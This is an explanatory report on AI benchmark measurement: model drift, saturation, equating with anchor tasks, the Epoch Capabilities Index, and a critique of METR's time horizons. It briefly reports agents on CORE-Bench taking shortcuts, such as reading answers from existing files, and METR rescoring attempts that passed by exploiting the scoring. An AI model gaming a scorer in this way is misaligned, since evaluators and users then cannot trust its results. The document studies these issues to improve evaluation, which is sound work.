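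Such changes are fairly common. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 online model services from 10 providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely first tokens of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers looked for shifts in their averages too large to be chance. They found 37 probable changes on 29 services.

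Of those changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so using an open model through an online service does not guarantee that the model stays the same. The study covered only services that reveal probabilities, most of which run open models, so it doesn't show that closed models change less. Many of the changes may have been too small to affect a benchmark score, because the method can detect a single step of extra training.

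*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes in services that return only text. It looks for prompts where two candidates for the first token are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change in the model can change which one is more likely. An evaluator could run this check before and after a long test.

### Tasks that age

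China was the world's most populous country until about 2023. A benchmark that still lists "China" as the correct answer to a question about the most populous country marks an up-to-date model's answer wrong.

Software tasks can change over time even if nobody edits them. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, classified 56 failures on a corrected version of CORE-Bench Hard, which tests agents on reproducing published research. In six, the agent could not get software packages to work, and in another 14 it ran out of time after repeated failed repairs. In one task, incompatible versions of biology packages blocked the analysis, and the agents that succeeded had to patch the paper's code to run on a newer version of R.

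Some of these failures have causes other than age, and repairing old code is part of what CORE-Bench is meant to test. But a task can need more repair each year, so the same score may reflect more ability in 2028 than in 2026.

A leaderboard's organizers can also change a test without changing its name. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) looks for such changes by comparing saved copies, from different dates, of the results published by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. It counts a benchmark as a new version when more than half of the models listed on both dates changed score and the median change was at least one percentage point. By this rule, the 33 benchmarks the paper kept had 40 versions in total. The rule works because a change to the test moves most models' scores at once, while a silent change to one model moves only that model's score.

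### When the best models become indistinguishable

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest that seems achievable. If the top models are indistinguishable but still score far below that level, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may make scores differ again.

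Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. S is close to 1 when that difference is small compared with SE, and Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" when S is 0.7 or more. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen tasks to hundreds of thousands, so they calculate SE as if a test of n tasks had only √n tasks. Otherwise, the largest benchmarks would hardly ever count as saturated.

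That choice has a large effect on S. If the best model solves 62% of 400 tasks and the fifth best solves 58%, the formula uses 20 as the number of tasks, which gives an SE of 15.5 points and an S of 0.94. Using all 400 would give an SE of 3.5 points and an S of 0.26. The example also shows that the index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, since S is 0.94 even though the best model still fails 38% of the tasks.

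By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks had high saturation. The share was 42.9% among those released in the previous two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers analyzed all the properties together, age and the number of tasks had the most consistent associations with saturation. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because SE shrinks as n grows. Changing how SE depends on n left the order of the benchmarks much the same but moved about four-fifths of them into a different category. The study therefore provides better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many have high saturation.

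Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Some, including ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles, still separated the top models after years of use. But crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, so age may explain part of the apparent advantage of expert writing.

### What the result on hidden tests shows

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and hidden test data, and they advise builders not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden test data. If two of them were saturated, the 95% Wilson interval for the saturation rate among hidden benchmarks would run from 15% to 85%, so secrecy could slow saturation a great deal, or speed it up, without this study detecting it.

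Even a much larger study would not show that contamination is harmless, because saturation and contamination are different problems. A hidden test saturates when models learn to do its tasks, as its builders hoped. Contamination can push all the top scores together, but if only one of the five models has seen the answers, it widens the gap and lowers the saturation index. A hidden test might therefore saturate as quickly as a public one and still give much more trustworthy scores before then. Researchers could test this by splitting a set of new tasks at random, publishing half, and tracking scores on both halves for several years.

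### What CORE-Bench could still measure

Nadgir and colleagues object to replacing a benchmark as soon as its scores bunch together. After an agent built on Claude Code reached nearly the maximum score on the 45 tasks of CORE-Bench Hard, Nadgir and colleagues read the logs of the best agents. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as an answer the agent could read from an existing file without running the analysis. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these faults.

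The corrected version has 39 tasks, ten of them new. It was saturated too, with one agent scoring 100% and several scoring 97.4% (38 of 39 tasks). A second set of 19 tasks, mostly from fields the original left out, such as physics and engineering, gave similar results. That suggests the skill carries over, but a set this small would reveal only a large drop, since even a score of 17 out of 19 is compatible with a true success rate of 69%.

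The saturated benchmark still separated agents in other ways. GPT-5.3-Codex was as accurate as GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort and cost about 60% less. GPT-5.4 at medium effort scored 94.9% in one harness and 51.3% in another. In repeated runs, five agents succeeded 93% of the time on average but reported a mean confidence of 32%, and their confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

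High scores also raised the question of how much the agents help people. Five researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in 50 sessions, 25 of which were randomly assigned to use an agent. Sessions without an agent took 2.11 times as long. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 manual sessions reached the three-hour limit. The participants were all members of the research team with degrees in data science, so other people might gain more or less.

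The way a model solves easy tasks may also indicate how it would do on harder ones. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), AI judges compared pairs of correct solutions to tasks that the best earlier models had all solved. When these comparisons were used to predict ability on harder tasks, the squared error was less than a fifth of a baseline's, but the baseline was easy to beat because it treated new models as no better than the average model of the previous half-year. In mathematics and science, where the researchers could test earlier periods, the judges failed to beat it in four of ten cases. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, so the method seems least reliable when models change most.

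### Freeze, refresh, repair or retire

| Response | Which scores stay comparable | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze the test and rerun old models | Those from the same tasks, harness and software | Exposure keeps growing, and providers withdraw old models |
| Refresh the tasks on a schedule | Those from the same release | Releases differ in difficulty, and new tasks are expensive |
| Repair faulty tasks | Those regraded or rerun after the repair | Older published scores no longer match |
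| Retire the test | None after that date, unless something links it to its successor | Other uses of the test end too |

Rerunning an old model can reveal changes in the test. Suppose an open-weight model with saved parameters scored 50% last year and scores 46% on the same tasks now. Something, perhaps an updated website, has made the test harder. If the change lowered every model's score equally, a rise from 58% for last year's best model to 70% for this year's understates the improvement by about four points.

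LiveBench and LiveCodeBench are the best-known refreshed benchmarks. LiveBench uses questions based on recent material such as mathematics competitions and news articles. LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems with their publication dates, so a tester can use only those that appeared after a model's training ended. Both designs limit models' exposure to the questions during training, but *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* notes that writing and checking tasks takes so much time and money that it is hard for updates to keep up with the models.

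If the builder has kept the models' full responses, correcting an answer key requires only regrading them. Rewording a task still means running every model again. Retiring a benchmark makes sense when too much of it is broken or leaked, as OpenAI decided about SWE-bench Verified. A benchmark that models have mastered can still be useful for measuring cost or reliability.

### Linking two versions with anchor tasks

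Suppose model A scores 70% on version 1 of a benchmark and model B later scores 60% on version 2. Educational testers would equate the versions, which means putting the scores on one scale. They usually link the versions through anchor tasks, which appear in both.

The Rasch model, the simplest way to use them, gives the chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty β as

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

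Equivalently, θ − β is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, ln(P/(1 − P)), in units called logits. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance, and one that is a logit better has a 73% chance. Equating then takes three steps:

1. Use several models' results on each version to estimate the difficulty of every task, setting the average difficulty of each version to zero.
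2. Compare the anchors on the two scales. Suppose they average 0.5 in version 1 and −0.3 in version 2. They are the same tasks, so they seem easier in version 2 only because the tasks around them are harder, by 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8 logits.
3. Add that difference to B's result. A score of 60% is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 logits, which becomes 1.21 on the scale of version 1, or 77%.

Model B is therefore probably better than model A, despite its lower score.

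The calculation treats all tasks within a version as equally difficult. If their difficulties vary by 1.5 logits, as in the earlier example of a mixed model, B's converted score is about 73%, because a shift in difficulty has little effect on B's success rate on tasks that are already very easy or very hard for it. Testers should therefore use each task's own difficulty when they have it.

The link has a margin of error too. If 20 models took each version and solved about half of the anchors, each difficulty estimate would have a standard error of about 0.45 logits. With ten anchors, the standard error of the link would be 0.2 logits, which adds about 3.5 points of uncertainty to B's 77%. Using forty anchors would halve this added uncertainty.

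Anchor tasks of medium difficulty are the most useful. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency*, the information a task gives about a model's ability is P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of solving it. That is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 99%, so a nearly saturated anchor gives about a twenty-fifth as much information.

### When an anchor leaks

Anchors have to stay in use, so they have more time to leak than other tasks. Suppose one of the ten anchors has reached the training data of models that took version 2, which makes it seem 3 logits easier than it is. The average anchor then seems 0.3 logits easier, and version 2 seems 1.1 logits harder than version 1 instead of 0.8. B's converted score rises from 77% to 82%. The converted score of every other model that took version 2 also rises by 0.3 logits, even if the leaked task wasn't in that model's training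 data.

Testers check for such drift by comparing the anchors with one another. Nine of them would differ by about 0.8 logits between the versions, and the leaked one by 3.8. Each difference has a standard error of about 0.63, so the leaked anchor is nearly five standard errors from the rest. Dropping it brings the link back to 0.8. A leak that shifted an anchor by one logit would be hard to detect, but it would move the link by only 0.1. Testers should choose the cutoff for dropping an anchor before they see how the choice affects the ranking.

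Comparing anchor items with each other won't reveal leaks if most of them have leaked, because the clean ones then look like the exceptions. An old model can provide an independent check if its training ended before version 1 was published. If it scores 60% on version 1 and 40% on version 2, the second version is 0.81 logits harder, and leaks cannot have affected this estimate.

Researchers can also use whole benchmarks as anchors. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which estimates quality-adjusted changes in the price of AI services, links two eras of models through ten benchmarks and tests whether the link drifts. Each anchor needed scores from both eras and had to still separate recent models, which old benchmarks often fail to do.

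### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to link benchmarks over several years is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Overview* describes it as a single scale built from 41 benchmarks. The index links benchmarks through models that have been tested on more than one of them. If a model has been tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, its two scores help show how much harder the new one is.

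Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark of difficulty D is

1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the Rasch formula with whole benchmarks in place of tasks and an added slope, α, that measures how sharply a benchmark separates models. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, ARC-AGI and the machine-learning test WeirdML have the same difficulty, but a model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 more to do so on WeirdML.

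The formula fits equally well if every capability and difficulty shifts by the same amount, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

Only differences between ECI scores are meaningful. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, estimates that one generation of models corresponds to a difference of about 12 points. The gap between the best available model and the models evaluated in newly published papers grew from 7.6 points in April 2023 to 22.5 in April 2026. The audit calls ECI the "least-bad option" for measuring this gap because release dates alone can't distinguish a company's strongest model from a cheaper one released on the same day.

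ECI assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. In support of this, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between 17 benchmarks. But Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a possible second dimension, on which models good at agent tasks tend to be weaker at vision and mathematics. A specialized model can therefore get a low ECI and still be the best choice for its specialty.

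The distances between models on the scale are less certain than their order. Epoch AI says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. A slightly different curve might fit the data equally well and rank the models in much the same order, but stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

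Epoch AI reports that the best models have gained 14 points a year on the index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Many newer benchmarks test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the skills developers train reasoning models for. Adding these benchmarks can skew the index toward reasoning models, so part of the acceleration may come from the change in tests. Epoch AI acknowledges that the speedup may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check. Recalculating the trend using only benchmarks that cover both periods would help show how much of the acceleration is due to the change in tests, but few cover a wide enough range.

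Flaws in the scores that ECI combines also affect the index. Some scores come from developers, who may have reported only their best results, although Epoch reduces this problem by adding its own tests and independent leaderboards. The formula gives each benchmark a fixed difficulty, so if a test leaks, the models that benefit appear more capable, just as with a leaked anchor. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than developers of proprietary models do. If so, the index understates how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones.

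Difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are, because hardly any model has yet scored well on them. Epoch recalculates all the estimates together as new results arrive, so a model's ECI can change even if nobody has retested it. Anyone who quotes an ECI value should therefore give the date of the calculation, and anyone who compares two values should take both from the same calculation.

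## Checking a published result: METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit, measures what AI systems can do without human help. Its best-known result is a chart of models' "50% time horizons". A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. On the chart, the horizons of the best models rise exponentially with release date.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the *New York Times* compared METR's time-horizon chart to Moore's law and that the chart helped start campaigns to slow AI development. They also point out that a time horizon is a statistical estimate, not a direct measurement. It depends on the tasks METR chose, the people who attempted them and the curve METR fitted to the results.

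### How METR calculates a horizon

Alexander Barry sets out the calculation in a March 2026 research note for METR. The current suite has 228 tasks, and the calculation has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt a task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For times of two and eight hours, that is √(2 × 8), or four hours. If there are no successful times, a researcher estimates the length.
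2. The AI model attempts every task several times, typically eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to task length, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.
4. METR repeats the fit on resampled data to get a 95% interval.

The curve in the third step is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, close to the fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the predicted success rate is 98% for a one-minute task, 82% for a one-hour task and 40% for a 24-hour task. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is about 1.2 hours here.

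The tasks belong to about 80 families of up to 20 similar tasks each, so METR gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 then counts as four tasks, the same number the design effect gives for a within-family correlation of 0.2. To calculate the interval, METR draws families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. It refits the curve each time and reports the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

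### The claims people make from it

Many people use the chart for forecasting. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes using the trend in January to predict that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, after joining METR, she thought this was much too low. The essay *METR Time Horizons* takes the trend as a sign that artificial general intelligence may be about three years away. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) puts the doubling time into an economic model of AI research, and progress became self-sustaining in 49% of the simulations.

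METR rejects several popular readings of a horizon. The main ones appear in the FAQ of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and in a January 2026 note for METR by Thomas Kwa, one of the main authors of the original paper:

- A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. The two hours are a person's time, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.
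- It doesn't mean that the agent can do all the intellectual work a person can do in two hours, because most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.
- It doesn't mean that people can delegate every shorter task. Some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time.
- An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can automate all jobs.

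A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa still defends the long-run trend, which he puts at one doubling every six to seven months. He considers it much more important than any one model's horizon.

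### How METR chose the tasks

The suite combines 66 very short software tasks, 157 tasks from the HCAST collection and five machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench. METR did not draw them from a sampling frame of software work, so they may not be representative of it.

One likely source of skew is that METR, like most benchmark builders, mainly writes tasks that models can't yet do but might manage in a year or two. Another is automatic scoring, because developers can train a model by trial and error on any task a program can grade, so models may be unusually good at such tasks. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic test.

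The type of work makes an even larger difference. When METR applied the same method to other fields, it found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. The software horizon alone therefore can't support a claim about AI in general.

### Human times

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced the current suite in January 2026, reports that 31 tasks take eight hours or more and that only five of those have measured human times. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of all tasks, or about 66, lack usable measurements. If these include the other 26 long tasks, about 84% of long tasks have estimated lengths, compared with about 20% of the rest. The most capable models' horizons therefore depend most on the tasks whose lengths are least certain.

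Counting only successful attempts creates a bias too. Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours, and two others give up after six. METR would record about 2.4 hours, although the failures suggest that a typical person needs longer. Kwa explains that METR leaves failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

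Random error in the human times probably has the opposite effect on the best models. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest will tend to be ones whose lengths are overestimated, which is another case of regression to the mean. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though Barry can't rule out any figure from 0% to 60%.

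Such errors affect the long-run trend less because it covers a wide range of task lengths. A 10,000-fold increase in horizon is about 13.3 doublings. If every long task were half as long as METR thinks, there would be 12.3 doublings, and the doubling time would be only about 8% longer. The same error matters much more over a short period. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, or 2.4 doublings. Halving the upper figure would leave only 1.4. ErnestScribbler also warns that more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and could change the doubling time. Testing this would require data that METR has not released.

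### Harnesses and working conditions

METR tries each new model on a small set of development tasks, chooses a suitable harness and then runs the main test. This procedure better supports a claim about what a model can do with a good setup than one about how models perform under identical conditions. Reviewers also check for attempts that passed by exploiting the scoring, and rescore them where necessary.

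When METR moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran five models in both on the same tasks. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. In paired comparisons, success rates differed significantly only for GPT-4o and o3, which both did better in Vivaria. METR had also tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex against its own harnesses and found no significant difference, although critics objected that its harnesses were weaker than commercial coding agents.

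The conditions for the human contractors also affect how to interpret the result. METR's contractors average about five years of relevant experience and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. Like the agents, they start without knowing the project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. A two-hour horizon may correspond to far less than two hours of work by someone who already knows the code.

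The tasks are also tidier than the work in most jobs. They are self-contained, have clear instructions and a definite test of success, and don't require working with other people. METR found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks. Similarly, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the organization's standard for an employee.

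### Public tasks and deliberate practice

Most of METR's tasks are private, but 34 of the 228 (15%) are public, including all five from RE-Bench. Using only the private tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by at most 5% to 10%. The exception in Barry's analysis was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

That drop could be a sign of contamination, but the evidence is weak. Opus 4.6 passed at least 86% of its attempts at four RE-Bench tasks on which Opus 4.5 had passed 50% or less. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. The four tasks involve optimizing code, and Opus 4.6 is also strong on other tasks of that kind. Even if none has leaked, a few tasks can move the estimate this much.

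A developer could also raise its model's measured time horizon without seeing any private task. In late 2025, critics pointed out that the first suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that included the best models' horizons at the time. METR's collaborators had published short descriptions of the tasks, many of which were in cybersecurity and machine learning. Developers were already training models heavily in both fields, so practice on similar problems could raise the models' scores even if nobody intended to game the test.

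As a rough estimate, fourteen tasks spread evenly over two doublings of length make seven per doubling, so solving one more would raise the horizon by about a seventh of a doubling, or 10%, and solving two more would raise it by about 22%. That is enough to change the order of two models with similar horizons, but far too little to create a trend of many doublings. It would be more serious if every developer systematically trained models on such problems, because horizons on METR's tasks could then grow faster than horizons on other work.

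The logistic fit doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't produce an exponential trend by itself, though the critics also suspected that it almost guaranteed one. If developers had released the same models over twice as long a period, the horizons would be the same but the trend would be half as steep.

### From version 1 to version 1.1

In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised the description or human completion time of another 53. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured before.

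| | Version 1 | Version 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |

Progress looked faster because the estimated horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it attributes to not having rigid rules for selecting tasks. The doubling times also come from slightly different sets of models.

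METR measures tasks by how long they take humans, which is supposed to put different suites on one scale without equating them through anchor tasks. This works only if tasks of the same human length are about equally hard for models in both versions of the suite, and the 57% fall in GPT-4's time horizon suggests that some were not. The revision left about 102 tasks unchanged, and these could serve as anchors for checking whether the condition holds.

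On March 3, METR made a second revision to correct a mistake in the curve fitting. The program had penalized steep curves, which made all of them slightly too shallow. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length and overstates the horizon. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Comparing a horizon published in February with one published in April would therefore mix a change in models with a change in the calculation.

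### Reading the interval for Claude Opus 4.5

The estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 show how to read a published horizon. The last row comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which quotes METR's data file as it stood in October 2026.

| Estimate | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21.1 hours |
| Version 1.1, January 2026 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
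| Version 1.1, October 2026 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |

The estimated horizon hardly changed, but the interval became much narrower, mainly because the new suite has more long tasks. The latest interval's upper limit is still 3.9 times its lower limit, a gap of almost two doublings. At version 1.1's rate of one doubling every 131 days, that is more than eight months of progress. Kwa wrote about the first estimate that he had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

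The interval accounts for random variation in the choice of tasks and in the model's attempts. It doesn't account for errors in the human times, the choice of curve, or the difference between these tasks and other work. According to ErnestScribbler, accounting for errors in the human times would widen models' intervals by 14%.

Determining whether Opus 4.5 is better than GPT-5, whose January interval was 2.0 to 8.0 hours, takes a paired comparison. The published intervals overlap, and they can't provide that comparison because METR resamples the tasks separately for each model. Anyone with METR's public data could make it by resampling the same tasks for both models and calculating the ratio of their horizons each time. Kwa expects somewhat smaller errors for such comparisons but still considers a lead of 10% or 20% meaningless.

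### How much depends on the curve

In a March analysis, Barry tested other reasonable ways to calculate the horizons. The suite was nearly saturated by then, so the estimates for the best models depended heavily on assumptions.

| Change to the analysis | Recent models' 50% horizons | 80% horizons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use another reasonable curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by as much as 100% |
| Use only private tasks | Usually similar; Opus 4.6 down 40% | Mostly down |
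| Treat tasks over 8 hours as 8 hours long | Down 10% to 15% | Little change |
| Correct for random error in human times | Down by perhaps 30% | Up by perhaps 20% |

One experiment shows why the curve matters. Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes counted as a pass. This could only improve the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The standard curve implies that a strong model will almost never fail a very easy task. Real models occasionally do, and those failures make the fitted curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Removing them made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

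Barry also checked how well each curve predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Like splitting data by block, this keeps closely related tasks from appearing in both the fit and the test. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best. Estimating a separate steepness for each model apparently added more noise than information.

Combining two of these changes, using only private tasks and correcting for errors in human times, lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 5 hours and 20 minutes, less than half the published figure. That is at the bottom of METR's interval, which Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. Most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizon, so 12 hours was probably too high for this kind of task, although counting failed human attempts would offset some of the reduction.

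### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian examined whether equal steps on the chart represent equal gains in ability. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a spline, a flexible curve fitted to the data, and used the same spline for all 26 AI systems in their analysis. A second version also estimated each task's difficulty separately and allowed for similarities between tasks in the same family.

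The relationship between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is for AI was close to a straight line overall but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Both versions predicted held-out task families better than the standard approach on all 12 of the researchers' measures. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of these models' revised horizons fell outside METR's original intervals. The old and new curves were nearly the same for the strongest models, so the finding changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points.

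Nguyen and Fithian's second version also gives each AI system an ability score without converting difficulty into human time. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore track general ability on the suite very closely even where its units of minutes and hours are misleading. The match supports an earlier criticism that horizons add little to ordinary accuracy except a more intuitive unit.

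The researchers do not dispute the exponential growth. They also assume that METR's tasks are representative and its human times are accurate, so their results don't address the criticisms of those assumptions. They warn that the relationship could bend again for tasks longer than those in the current suite.

The curve also can't show how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the curve's shape even if the risk stayed constant within each task, so the shape is not enough to support some analysts' conclusion that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. In Zhao's experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The first hour of an eight-hour task may therefore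 be harder than a one-hour task.

### The newest estimates

The longest task in version 1.1 takes less than about 30 hours, so the 66-hour upper limit for Opus 4.6 came from extending the curve far beyond the data. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

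METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

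The original trend implied a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Getting there from 40 hours takes about two more doublings, which would last until mid-2027 at the new rate, or early 2028 at the original rate of one doubling every seven months. Both dates assume that the new suite's hours are equivalent to the old one's. Checking this would require testing some of the same models on both suites.

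The update also tested models on work that depends on judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Rapid growth on tasks with checkable answers may therefore overstate progress on other parts of AI research.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar criticism with data from inside AI companies. Naam finds that projected horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. But he calculated those projections from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not METR's own measurements. The comparison is better evidence against applying the trend to everyday research than against METR's results on its own tasks.

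### Claims, evidence and verdicts

| Claim | Main evidence | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horizons on tasks like METR's have grown exponentially | The trend covers many doublings, and ErnestScribbler's variations changed the doubling time by less than 10% | Well supported |
| Growth has become faster since 2023 | Both versions show it, but the rate depends on the choice of tasks and on estimated human times | Probably true; the exact rate is uncertain |
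| Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4.9 hours | The interval is 2.7 to 10.4 hours and leaves out some errors | Reasonable to within a factor of about two, for this kind of task |
| One model is better because its horizon is 10% longer | One or two tasks can make that difference | Not supported |
| A tenfold rise always means the same gain in ability | Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes | False for that range; untested for the longest tasks |
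| A model has a horizon of exactly 40 hours on version 1.1 | The suite has no tasks that long, and METR calls results above 16 hours unreliable | Evidence of a long horizon, but not of its length |
| People can safely delegate any task shorter than the horizon | Success is only 50% at the horizon, and the 80% horizon can be a tenth as long | False, and METR rejects it |
| A model can do a professional's job for that many hours | The tasks are tidy, need little background knowledge and have automatic scoring | Not supported, and METR rejects it |
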